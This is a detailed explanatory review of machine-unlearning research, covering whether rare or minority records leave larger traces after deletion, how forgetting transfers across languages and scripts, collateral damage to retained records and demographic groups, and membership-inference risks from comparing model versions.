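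A simpler way to predict which records will be hard to remove is to average the model's confidence in the right answer for each record throughout training. Zhao and colleagues found that records with low average confidence tend to be highly memorised and were harder for most methods to unlearn. Collecting these confidences during training adds little overhead, so a developer could compare groups before the first deletion request arrives.

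## Are rare groups in a language model's training data forgotten less well?

In the main experiment on this question (Wei et al., 2025), records with rare values usually ended up further from the retrained reference than random records did. Much of that difference existed before any unlearning, and its size depends heavily on how one calculates it. Later studies of languages found that a model can pass a forgetting test in English but fail the same test in Hindi.

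### Swapping one rare value into an ordinary email

Wei and colleagues used about 536,000 emails from 158 employees of the energy company Enron and about 118,000 statements of fact from cases at the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR). A US regulator had made the emails public after an investigation. The researchers chose telephone area codes and email domains in the emails, and the year of judgment in the court cases, as details whose values range from very common to very rare. The Houston area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times in the emails. The code 484, from Allentown, occurs once, so a random forget set would almost never include it.

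They fine-tuned two pretrained language models on this text. They trained GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, on 10,000 records, and Llama-2, which has seven billion, on 50,000. For Llama-2 they used LoRA, a technique that updates only a small set of added weights. The paper sets the forget set at 1% of the training data, which is 100 records for GPT-2 and would be 500 for Llama-2, although the appendix also describes sets of 100 for Llama-2.

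The experiment compares three forget sets:

- **Random:** records chosen at random from those that contain the detail in question.
- **Canary:** the same records, with that detail replaced by the rarest value. A canary is a record that researchers alter or insert on purpose to measure its effect on the model.
- **Minority:** real records that contain the rarest values.

For example, an email that ends "call me on 713-555-0142" becomes a canary when 713 changes to 484. Real emails with rare area codes may also differ from other emails in topic, length or style, so comparing the minority set with the random set mixes these differences. The canaries differ from the random emails only in the area code. The retained emails are the same in both cases, so both can use the same retrained reference. If the canaries leave a larger trace, the area code must be the reason.

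The swap gives all the canaries the same code, so 484 appears about 100 times in each pass through GPT-2's training data. The code is rare only in that hardly any retained emails contain it. The result therefore applies more directly to a small group whose members all ask for deletion than to one person with a unique value.

Each unlearning method could use at most ten units of compute, where one unit is a training pass over as many records as the forget set holds. Retraining GPT-2 for five passes over the 9,900 retained records would take 495 units. The researchers stopped a method early if it raised the model's perplexity on the training data by more than one point. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model chooses between, so lower is better. Gradient ascent exceeded that limit after one pass.

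### At least 20% more leakage?

The table shows PrivLeak, the relative gap in AUC from the retrained reference, for the emails with phone numbers under the simple loss-based attack. Positive values mean under-unlearning and negative values mean over-forgetting.

| Method | GPT-2, random | GPT-2, canary | GPT-2, minority | Llama-2, random | Llama-2, canary | Llama-2, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
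| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Random labels | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.210 | −0.242 | −0.084 | −0.055 |
| Retraining the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.057 | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| Fine-tuning the last layers | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.337 | 0.057 | 0.236 | 0.168 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.327 | −0.074 | −0.184 | −0.040 |
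| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| Langevin | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.033 | 0.180 | 0.104 |

"Random labels" trains the model on random words in place of the forgotten text. The two last-layer methods train only the last three layers, using only retained records. One resets those layers first, and the other continues from their existing weights. Langevin unlearning adds noise during training.

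Wei and colleagues report at least 20% more leakage for minorities in most cases. They compare PrivLeak values by size, ignoring sign, so over-forgetting also counts as leakage. By that rule, the claim holds for the minority set in 55 of 63 comparisons on GPT-2 (seven methods, three kinds of detail and three attacks). On Llama-2 it holds in 46 of 63, and 16 of the 17 exceptions involve negative PrivLeak values. For random labels on Llama-2 with email domains, these counts use the underlying AUCs, because the published PrivLeak row mostly repeats the figures for NegGrad+. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same few forget sets.

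Part of the excess comes from PrivLeak's formula, which divides by the AUC on the retrained reference. That AUC is usually lower for rare records because a model that was not trained on them predicts them poorly. After gradient ascent on GPT-2, the AUC was 0.040 above the reference for both the random and the minority emails. Dividing by the reference AUCs, 0.448 and 0.315, turns these equal differences into 0.089 and 0.127, an apparent excess of 42%.

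Before unlearning, the excess is smaller without the division in five of six cases, and it doesn't disappear in any. It grows for Llama-2 with the year of judgment, where the reference AUC was higher for the rare records:

| Model and detail | Minority excess in PrivLeak | Minority excess in plain AUC difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, area code | 79% | 26% |
| GPT-2, email domain | 278% | 47% |
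| GPT-2, year of judgment | 33% | 26% |
| Llama-2, area code | 187% | 131% |
| Llama-2, email domain | 248% | 107% |
| Llama-2, year of judgment | 35% | 70% |

The plain differences are small. On GPT-2 with area codes, they are 0.107 for the minority emails and 0.085 for the random ones. With 100 forgotten records, a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, and the researchers used only one random seed. One such result would be weak evidence, but the minority records have the larger difference in all six rows. The canaries are stronger evidence because they share their text with the random emails, and their difference on GPT-2 was even larger, at 0.117.

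A high PrivLeak also doesn't mean that a simple attack would expose anyone. Before unlearning, the AUC for GPT-2's minority emails was 0.422, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An outsider who ranked emails by loss would therefore have judged these emails less likely to be training data than ordinary emails the model had never seen. To detect that the model had trained on them, the outsider would need to know the typical loss on such emails for a model that hadn't, which shadow models can show.

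### Which part of the gap does unlearning create?

Before any unlearning, GPT-2's PrivLeak was 0.190 for random emails and 0.340 for minority emails. An unlearning method starts with that gap, so the share of each starting value it removes shows whether it treats the two sets alike. Gradient ascent removed (0.190 − 0.089)/0.190 = 53% for random emails and (0.340 − 0.127)/0.340 = 63% for minority emails. The problem with the formula doesn't affect these shares, because the reference AUC cancels out.

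By this measure, most methods didn't discriminate much against the minority emails. Random labels removed 38% from both sets. NegGrad+, SCRUB and fine-tuning the last layers removed 12% or less from either set, so nearly all of the gap they left existed before unlearning.

Retraining the last layers is the clear exception. It removed 86% of the leakage for random emails but only 64% for minority emails. Minority emails leaked 79% more than random ones before unlearning and more than four times as much afterwards. This may be because the frozen layers had learned more from the minority emails, and retraining left those layers unchanged.

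A control experiment in the paper's appendix points to another explanation. Wei and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2 without the forget set, using the same ten units of compute. This model had never trained on the forgotten emails, yet its PrivLeak was 0.083 for the minority set and 0.004 for the random set. Up to two thirds of the 0.124 that remained after retraining the last layers could therefore arise without any memory of the emails. Both models were badly undertrained, with perplexities above 23 compared with about 12.7 for the full reference. A model that has barely adapted to the Enron emails may not yet distinguish the unusual ones from the rest, which would raise their AUC relative to the reference.

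Gradient ascent removed a larger share from the minority emails, but it also damaged the model more. GPT-2's perplexity on test emails rose from 12.7 to 13.2 when the forget set was random, and to 14.1 when it held minority emails. This damage affects everyone who uses the model, including people whose records were never in the forget set.

### Why the values turn negative on Llama-2

On Llama-2, gradient ascent left a PrivLeak of −0.562 for random emails and −0.464 for minority emails. By this measure, it over-forgot the random emails more, but neither group's result means much because the perplexities rose from about 9.5 to between two and eight billion. A model that guessed uniformly among Llama-2's roughly 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) would have a perplexity of about 32,000, so this model was confidently predicting the wrong text.

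Ascent pushed both sets to almost the same place. The AUC was 0.253 for random emails and 0.252 for minority emails. The retrained reference had an AUC of 0.579 on the random emails and 0.470 on the minority ones, so the random emails had further to fall:

(0.253 − 0.579)/0.579 ≈ −0.56 and (0.252 − 0.470)/0.470 ≈ −0.46.

The court cases gave the opposite result. When the rare detail was the year of judgment, gradient ascent on Llama-2 gave scores of −0.046 for random records and −0.624 for minority ones. In these experiments, over-forgetting did not consistently affect one group more than the other, whereas under-unlearning usually affected the rare records more.

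Wei and colleagues recommend judging a method by its largest absolute PrivLeak across the three forget sets. This stops a good result on random records from hiding a bad one on rare records. But this number doesn't show which set had the worst result, or whether the method removed too little or too much.

### Noise halves the leak and keeps the gap

Wei and colleagues found that Langevin unlearning gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. During the original training, this method limits how far any one record can move the weights and adds random noise to every update. To unlearn, it continues the same noisy training on only the retained records. Its formal guarantee is too loose to be useful in practice, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

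Nearly all the benefit came from the noisy training. On GPT-2 with area codes, noisy training alone lowered PrivLeak from 0.190 to 0.097 for random emails and from 0.340 to 0.170 for minority emails. The unlearning step then lowered them only to 0.093 and 0.157. Perplexity rose from 12.7 to about 13.9, and almost all of that increase also came from the noisy training.

A developer therefore can't get most of this protection by applying the method to a model already trained in the ordinary way. The noise also roughly halved the leak for both sets, so the minority emails still leaked about 70% more than the random ones. More noise didn't change that ratio much. When the researchers raised the noise eightfold from its lowest setting, the values after unlearning fell from 0.21 to 0.07 for random emails and from 0.37 to 0.13 for minority emails, while perplexity rose from 12.3 to 14.4.

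### From area codes to demographic minorities

The experiments support the claim that records tend to leave a larger trace when they contain a value that occurs in the forget set and hardly anywhere else. This is narrower than the claim that minorities are forgotten less well, because an area code shows where someone obtained a telephone number, and a year of judgment doesn't describe a group of people.

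This claim applies to a demographic group only to the extent that its members' records share something that other records lack. Welsh recordings in a mostly English collection meet this condition because almost all of their audio differs from the rest. If an ethnic minority employee's work emails read like everyone else's, they may leave no larger trace than a colleague's.

The size of the effect doesn't transfer either. It differed several-fold between area codes, email domains and years, and a group with many shared features could fall above or below that range. Each of its records might leave a larger trace because more of it is unusual, or a smaller one because members' records help the model predict one another. The experiment also treats every record as a separate individual, whereas a real deletion request would cover all of a person's emails, which resemble each other and may be harder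 to remove together.

Some newer work on models that process images does use demographic groups. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* examines groups defined by age and gender in photographs of celebrities. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) introduces a benchmark for language models that also take images. It uses membership inference, among other tests, to measure forgetting when one group supplies most or all of the forget set. Both papers mainly study how an uneven deletion changes the model's treatment of groups, whereas the canary experiment isolates how much one rare value adds to the trace a record leaves.

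### Forgotten in English, remembered in Hindi

Language is a group characteristic that appears throughout a record, and several teams tested its effect on unlearning in 2026. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, reported what happens when a developer removes facts in one language and somebody asks about them in another. They used translations of TOFU, the dataset about invented authors, into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters.

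The unlearning method, UNLEARN, looks for directions in the model's weights that encode the facts to be forgotten. It keeps the parts that related tasks also need and subtracts the rest. A statistical test then compares the model's answers with those of a model trained without the facts. The method passes if the p-value is above 0.1, meaning the test found no clear difference. Utility combines nine measures of the model's remaining abilities.

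After forgetting in English, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave these results:

| Language of the questions | p-value | Result | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | Pass | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | Pass | 0.592 | 0.511 |
| Italian | 0.249 | Pass | 0.610 | 0.517 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | Pass | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 | Fail | 0.410 | 0.284 |

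The model failed the forgetting test only for Hindi in its own script, which also had the largest drop in utility, 31% compared with 3% for English. Aya 23, a model built for many languages, failed the test in native-script Hindi and Chinese but passed when the same languages were written in Latin letters.

The writing system therefore matters separately from the language. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, since human reviewers accepted 96.5% of the native-script Hindi items they checked and 94.25% of the romanized ones. But the gap between pass and fail is modest. A p-value of 0.174 means only that this test found no significant difference between the model and one that never learned the facts, which doesn't prove that the model has forgotten them. The facts are also synthetic, and the comparison across all languages covers only one unlearning method.

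When Lizzo and Heck removed the facts in native-script Hindi, Llama 3 passed the test in that script but failed it in English, with a p-value of 0.002. English utility also fell by 31%, while Hindi utility fell by only 6%. Both errors were worse outside the language used for unlearning, so Hindi isn't simply harder to forget. A developer who always unlearns in English will therefore tend to leave more information behind, and do more damage, in other languages.

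The finding about rare area codes concerned whose records leave a larger trace, whereas here the same fact is easier or harder to reach depending on how somebody asks for it. This exposes the person who asked for deletion, who may not speak Hindi, while the model's loss of ability affects people who use it in Hindi.

### Forgetting in a record's own language

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model developed in China, the TOFU facts in one language at a time. They then trained it to answer "I don't know" about some of TOFU's authors, either in the same language or in another. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers about those authors that were still correct when the questions were in the language in which it had learned the facts.

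| Language of the facts | Before unlearning | After unlearning in the same language | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |

Unlearning in the language of the record suppressed the answers about equally well in all five languages. Unlearning in English removed more than half of the correct answers in Turkish, which shares an alphabet with English, but only about a tenth in Russian and none in Chinese. If a company translated every deletion request into English before acting on it, Chinese speakers' data could remain almost untouched.

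These scores count correct answers, so they don't measure whether a membership test would still detect the records. Xiang and colleagues also restored much of the forgotten knowledge by adjusting the model's internal signals while it answered, which suggests that unlearning hid the facts more than it removed them.

*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) likewise found that unlearning mostly affected the language in which it was done, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), an earlier paper by the team behind the Hindi result, compared seven methods between English and Spanish. On the three multilingual models tested, only UNLEARN passed the test in a language other than the one used for unlearning. Unlearning in several languages at once improved the result for every language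 left out.

The direction in which forgetting transfers can matter as much as the pair of languages. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B about recent events in ten languages, then made it unlearn some of those events in one language at a time. They measured how much the model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set, unlearning in Bengali left an overlap of 0.519 in English, while unlearning in English left an overlap of 0.009 in Bengali.

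All six unlearning methods that Shao and colleagues tested over-forgot on average, both in the language of the unlearning and in the others, though most strongly in the language of the unlearning. A reference model retrained without the forgotten facts still gave answers that overlapped with the correct ones by 0.208 on average, through guesses and shared wording, and every unlearning method averaged less than that even in the other languages. Shao and colleagues describe forgetting across languages as incomplete because the overlap was higher in the other languages than in the language of the unlearning. The methods also damaged facts that the model was meant to keep. With negative preference optimization (NPO), a widely used method that trains a model away from the forgotten answers, overlap on retained facts was 0.739 in the language of the unlearning and 0.391 in the others.

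### Is a language with less training text harder to forget?

If rarity explained the differences between languages, models should forget less well in languages with little text available for training. In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts about invented people in 12 languages. They taught each model the facts in four languages, two with plenty of text and two with little, and then made it unlearn the facts about 1% of the people in all four.

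The results differed between the two models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the correct answer fell further in the well-resourced languages in seven of eight comparisons, as the rarity explanation predicts. In Gemma3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, it fell further in the well-resourced languages in four comparisons and further in the other languages in the remaining four. Hwang and colleagues found no general trend by amount of text or by script in languages they had left out of both training and unlearning.

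The choice of unlearning method made a clearer difference. LingTea, the only method in the comparison designed for several languages, had the best result on 69% of the measures in the languages used for unlearning and on 86% in the languages left out. It could also overshoot. In one Qwen setting, it drove the membership signal well past that of the retrained reference, which is over-forgetting. (Hwang and colleagues reverse the sign of PrivLeak, so their positive values correspond to negative ones in the table of email results.)

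Newer models may narrow the differences. Lizzo and Heck found in their earlier paper that forgetting across languages generally worked better in Llama 4 and Magistral than in their predecessors, and some failing scores rose above the pass mark. The Llama 4 version they tested has 109 billion parameters, compared with eight billion for Llama 3. But the newer models are also better at these languages, so the comparison can't show whether size or language ability made the difference.

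## How can forgetting some people's data harm groups whose data stays?

Forgetting some records can damage what a model learned from similar ones, because the model uses the same weights for both. For example, an unlearning step that lowers a speech recogniser's confidence in one Welsh recording also affects its confidence in others. Deletion can also harm the privacy of people whose data stays, because someone who compares the model before and after may be able to identify them.

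### A single step of gradient ascent

A hypothetical speech recogniser has four weights, one for each feature it can detect in a recording. It scores the correct transcript by multiplying each feature's strength by its weight and adding the results. A score of s gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−s). One Welsh speaker asks for their data to be deleted, while one other Welsh recording and one English recording stay.

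| Feature | Forgotten Welsh recording | Retained Welsh recording | Retained English recording | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in general | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Welsh sounds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| English sounds | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The deleted speaker's voice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |

At first, the forgotten recording scores 4 and the other two score 3. Suppose a model retrained without the forgotten recording would have the same weights, except for a zero in the last row. It would give that recording a score of 3.

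With the usual loss, a step of gradient ascent subtracts a multiple of the forgotten recording's feature strengths from the weights. If the multiple is 1/6, the recording's score drops from 4 to 3, the same as in the retrained model. A developer who checked only this recording would conclude that unlearning had worked perfectly.

However, the model's confidence in the retained Welsh recording has dropped from 95% to 90%, while its confidence in the English one has dropped only to 94% from 95%. The Welsh score fell five times as far because that recording has more in common with the forgotten one. The model also keeps 83% of the weight it gave to the deleted speaker's voice. The same step therefore removed too little of the deleted speaker's influence while also making the model forget too much of what it had learned from the retained Welsh speaker.

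Real networks have millions of weights and no labelled features, but a similar rule applies. If a developer takes a small step of size η up the gradient of the forgotten record's loss, then

change in the retained record's loss ≈ η × (retained record's gradient · forgotten record's gradient).

The dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If the total is positive, raising the loss on the forgotten record also raises it on the retained one. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) describes this conflict for gradient ascent, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) uses the same kind of product to evaluate unlearning methods for language models.

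The rule also makes the damage harder to repair. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), if the gradients of a retained record and a forgotten record are aligned, training the model further on the retained record also lowers the loss on the forgotten one, which can bring back some of what the model was supposed to forget. The more closely the gradients align, the more retained performance a developer must give up for the same amount of forgetting.

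### Damage concentrates near the forgotten records

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich prove a version of this for linear regression. They delete one record by gradient ascent and measure how much more error the model makes on a retained record than a retrained model would. To a close approximation, the extra squared error grows with the square of the overlap between the two records' features. In the speech example, the Welsh recording has an overlap of 5 with the forgotten recording and the English one has an overlap of 1, so by this formula the Welsh recording would have 25 times as much extra error.

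They found a similar pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits. After unlearning all the 9s, the digits that the network represented most similarly to 9 lost the most accuracy compared with retraining. This happened with both gradient ascent and random labels.

Training on the retain set can hide this harm without removing it. Dolgova and Stich analyse a simplified classifier that learns random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the whole retain set. With enough training, its answers on the retained records match the retrained model's again, but they can still differ on new records that share features with the forgotten ones. If a speech recogniser behaved the same way, the Welsh speakers in its training data would see no change, while other Welsh speakers might get worse transcripts. A developer who tested only the retain set would miss these errors.

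Even average accuracy on the retain set can hide damage to some of the images in it. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) chose 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images to forget, then found the most similar retained image of the same class for each. After removing duplicates, they had 4,575 images, about 13% of the retain set. If unlearning lowered accuracy on these images by ten percentage points and left the rest unchanged, accuracy on the whole retain set would fall by only 1.3 points.

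Since the damage depends on which records a developer removes, someone could craft deletion requests to make a model over-unlearn. Damage to a group may also add up without bad intent if its members send most of the requests.

### Changes inside the network

A model can change how it represents retained records without making more mistakes on them. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (June 2026) compared these internal changes with the effects of retraining. Their main experiment used seven methods to remove the airplane class from a CIFAR-10 classifier. For each method, they took the list of numbers that the network computes just before its answer, averaged it over many images, and recorded which direction the average moved during unlearning.

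They then compared this with the direction from the original model to a retrained one. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. As a benchmark, they compared an extra retrained model with the ten reference retrained models. The table shows this benchmark and five of the seven methods. UNSIR damages the model with artificial noise and then repairs it using retained data, and POUR-P edits the network's internal representation directly.

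| Model | Accuracy on retained images | Cosine, forgotten images | Cosine, retained images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra retrained model | 98.7% | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| SCRUB | 99.0% | 0.93 | −0.28 |
| SSD | 97.4% | 0.88 | −0.34 |
| Boundary shrinking | 84.3% | 0.88 | −0.28 |
| POUR-P | 98.4% | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| UNSIR | 27.6% | 0.70 | 0.14 |

SCRUB moved the forgotten images in nearly the same direction as retraining did, but moved the retained images in a partly opposite direction. In a separate comparison with a single retrained model, SCRUB shifted the retained images 4.6 times as far as retraining did.

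A negative cosine doesn't mean that the model got worse, though. SCRUB had a negative cosine, but its accuracy on retained images was slightly higher than the retrained model's. UNSIR had a positive cosine, but its accuracy on retained images was only 28%.

The benchmark of 0.54 may also reflect little of the effect of removing airplanes. Every training run gives a model some random quirks. If these are independent and similar in size, the shifts from the original model to two retrained models would have a cosine of about 0.5 on retained images, even if removing the airplanes had no effect on those images. This is because both shifts include a move away from the original model's quirks. An unlearning method that does not affect retained images need not make that move, so its cosine could be near zero without any harm. But the size of SCRUB's shift shows that it did affect them.

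Such hidden changes might matter when a developer trains the model further. Yong and colleagues trained several of the models on five airplane images until they recognised at least 90% of airplanes again. SCRUB's model reached this point after four or five passes, but by then it misclassified every test image from the other classes. The fully retrained models that reached it took 44 to 48 passes and still classified 36% to 58% of the other images correctly. SSD's model still classified 79% to 83% of them correctly, even though its cosine was more negative than SCRUB's, so the cosine doesn't predict which model will lose accuracy on the other classes.

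On harder datasets, some methods also damaged accuracy. After SSD removed one class from CIFAR-100, the model classified 64% of the retained images correctly, compared with 96% for a retrained model. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 23% and 78%. SSD had also weakened retained records in the seven-method benchmark on shopping data. All of these results are averages over the retained classes, so they don't show whether classes similar to the forgotten one lost the most.

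### Personal details outside the request

Making a language model forget some people's details can also make it forget other people's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and on personal details from the Enron emails. They tested 19 unlearning methods on a fifth of the personal details.

Before unlearning, the model answered 14.5% of direct questions about these details correctly. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the details, it correctly answered 0.49% of questions about that fifth and 0.43% of questions about the rest. Combining ascent with ordinary training on news articles made little difference to the model's accuracy on details outside the request. Its score on questions about the news fell only from 27.4 to 26.7, so a developer who used those questions to check for side effects would have found almost none.

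Chen and colleagues then examined which of the other details the model forgot most, measuring forgetting by the drop in the log-probability of the correct detail. After gradient ascent, this drop had a correlation of 0.73 with the dot product between that detail's gradient and the average gradient of the forget set, the same kind of product that predicts the effect of a single step. For NPO, the correlation was 0.55. Similarity in the model's internal representations correlated less strongly with forgetting, at most 0.36.

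In the Enron email network, how closely people were connected had almost no correlation with forgetting (about −0.05). If this holds more generally, a developer can't predict who will be affected from who knows whom. The people at risk are those whose records the model learned in a similar way to the deleted ones, and they may not know the person who asked for deletion.

The experiment doesn't measure harm to people whose data was meant to stay. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to forget all the personal details, including those outside the request, and they retrained their reference model without any of them. A developer who meant to keep the other four fifths could have trained on them during unlearning, which might have protected them. The Enron questions followed a single template, which may have made their gradients unusually similar.

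When forgetting spreads to people whose data stays, few of them would mind if a model could no longer recite their phone number. It would be more serious if a speech recogniser became worse at understanding them.

### Removing the label "young woman"

The most direct test on demographic groups is easy to misread. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They had it assign one of four labels to each of 19,962 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection: "a photo of a young woman", "a photo of a young man", and the same for an old woman and an old man. They then tried three ways of making three versions of CLIP forget young women.

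The first method erases the label "young woman", so CLIP has to choose one of the other three. The second also erases it, but blends its meaning into the remaining labels. The third is a projection. It finds the direction that leads from the average photograph of the other groups to the average photograph of a young woman, and removes that direction from every image and label. For the version of CLIP known as ViT-B/32, the percentages of correct labels work out as follows:

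| Group | Photographs | Original | Label erased | Label blended | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 10,331 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| Young men | 4,783 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 78.3 | 62.6 |
| Older women | 1,916 | 25.8 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 25.9 |
| Older men | 2,932 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 74.1 | 11.0 |

Erasing CLIP's label for young women raised its accuracy on older women by 71 percentage points. CLIP had been labelling most older women as young women, and once that label was gone, it labelled them "old woman" instead. Haruna and colleagues describe this as a transfer of accuracy from young women to older women, and their "redistribution score" counts it as a sign of bias, even though older women gained from the change.

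Young women are harmed because the model now mislabels all their photographs, most likely as "old woman". It previously labelled about 10,200 of these photographs correctly. Meanwhile, it now labels about 1,360 more photographs of older women correctly. The redistribution score doesn't reflect this harm because it averages the size of the changes for only the three retained groups, regardless of whether they are gains or losses.

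Two of the methods did damage retained groups. Blending the label into the others lowered accuracy for young men by 14 points, and by 14 to 26 points across the three versions of CLIP. The projection lowered accuracy by 30 points for young men and 34 for older men, almost exactly the drop for the young women it was meant to affect. Older men started with lower accuracy, so the projection removed about three quarters of their correct labels, compared with about a third for young women.

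Accuracy on older women didn't fall, although Haruna and colleagues say that the projection degraded all groups uniformly. So the group most similar to the forgotten one, here young women, isn't always the one that suffers. In CLIP's representation, photographs of older women are more similar on average to those of young women (a cosine similarity of 0.95) than photographs of young men are (0.89).

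A likely reason is that the projection removed much of what CLIP uses to tell men from women. About 80% of the photographs in the retained groups show men, so the direction from the average retained photograph to the average young woman probably has a lot to do with gender. Removing it would make men harder to recognise as men. CLIP already mislabelled older women most of the time, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

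These results provide little evidence of how a model would respond to individual deletion requests. The researchers didn't remove any training records or change CLIP's weights, and their "forget set" consisted of test images. Without a retrained model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the change would also appear in a model trained without young women. The researchers were also trying to remove a concept, which a personal erasure request doesn't require.

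The projection result carries over in one respect. A method that removes a direction several groups depend on can harm all of them, even if the developer chose that direction to affect only one. To measure how much harm this does when a developer deletes training records, and to whom, researchers would need to actually remove records and compare the resulting model with a retrained one.

### Two versions of a model reveal more than one

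Even full retraining can make it easier to identify people whose data stayed. The privacy onion experiment showed this for retained records close to the removed ones, even when someone has access only to the retrained model. Later studies considered someone who can query the model before and after a deletion. A person who asked for deletion might reasonably want this access to check that the company complied.

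Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier without 5% of its training data. They tried to tell the retained images from images the model had never seen. A test based on the model's confidence was right 82% of the time with the original model and 83% with the retrained one. A test based on the change in confidence between the two models was right 91% of the time. On photographs of house numbers, comparing the models raised accuracy from about 70% to 82%.

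Xue and colleagues explain that a model has memorised its retained images, so it stays confident about them after retraining, while its confidence in images it never saw varies more. The comparison worked less well after approximate unlearning than after full retraining, so more exact unlearning wouldn't solve this problem.

Some of the exposure may have little to do with deletion and come instead from letting outsiders query two versions of a model. Any two versions trained on the same people would probably show a similar pattern. The retrained models also generalised worse than expected. On a second type of network, accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images fell from 81% to 67% when only 5% of the training data was removed. Other differences between the training runs might therefore have made the comparison more revealing.

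Fu, Naderloui and colleagues found in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (May 2026) that retained records can become more exposed, even to someone who sees only the new model. On CIFAR-10, a standard membership test identified 80% of retained images as training data before deletion and more than 90% after full retraining. Their own test, which uses both the old and new models, identified 96%. They suggest that the model fits the remaining records more closely once the forget set is gone.

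These percentages count only the retained images that the tests correctly identified as training data. A test can identify more of them by classifying more images as training data, including images the model never saw, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the test got better at distinguishing training images from unseen ones. Xue and colleagues avoid this problem by counting both missed training images and unseen images misclassified as training data.

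Fu and colleagues also measured how well their test sorted images into forgotten, retained and never seen. On CIFAR-10, it scored 38% when neither version of the model was heavily overfitted (much more accurate on its training data than on new data), and 53% when both were. Guessing would score about 33%. If a model overfits more to a small group's records, comparing two versions may expose that group's retained members more than others. Neither team tested this or reported results for demographic groups.

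Protecting retained members usually makes the model less accurate or less informative. With a small CIFAR-10 classifier, Fu and colleagues compared three defences:

| Defence | Three-way test score | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 68% |
| Giving only the predicted label | 53% | 68% |
| Dropout | 44% | 63% |
| Differential privacy (ε = 5) | 35% | 50% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which reduces overfitting. Fu and colleagues consider it the best compromise of the three. Differential privacy brought the test's accuracy close to that of guessing, but the model misclassified half of the test images. A company could also withdraw the old version as soon as the new one is ready, although anyone who saved the old model's answers could still compare them with the new model's.

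## What happens when most deletion requests come from one group?

Deletion requests are skewed when a group's share of the requests is larger than its share of the data. Skewed requests can bias a model even when the developer retrains it from scratch. For example, if mainly wealthy older people ask for deletion, the older people left in the data are poorer on average than before, and a model retrained on the remaining data can learn to associate old age with low wealth.

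### Who asks for deletion?

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, treat the removal of personal data from a deployed model's weights as something people may one day be able to request. For now, the evidence on who asks for deletion comes from websites, search engines and other organisations.

In a survey by Spain's national statistics institute, INE, 22.7% of people aged 25 to 34 had asked a website to update or delete their personal data, compared with 5.9% of those aged 65 to 74. These percentages include people who don't use the internet, which probably explains part of the gap between the age groups. Men and women were almost equally likely to ask (16.6% and 15.7%), and the share varied little with the size of a person's town. In another INE survey, the share differed somewhat by region, and was 21.4% in Andalusia and 13.6% in Asturias.

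Request rates also differ by country. Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, analysed 3.2 million links that Europeans had asked Google to remove from search results for their names. People in France requested about 12 removals per thousand internet users, compared with about seven in Germany and the United Kingdom. The thousand requesters who submitted the most links made up 0.2% of all requesters but accounted for 16% of the links, and many of them were law firms or reputation management services.

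The EDPB found that customers seemed more willing to request erasure than employees, job applicants or people dealing with public services. Seven national authorities reported that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians were overrepresented among requesters. Most of the organisations surveyed had received no requests in two years, so at many of them a few people could make up the whole forget set.

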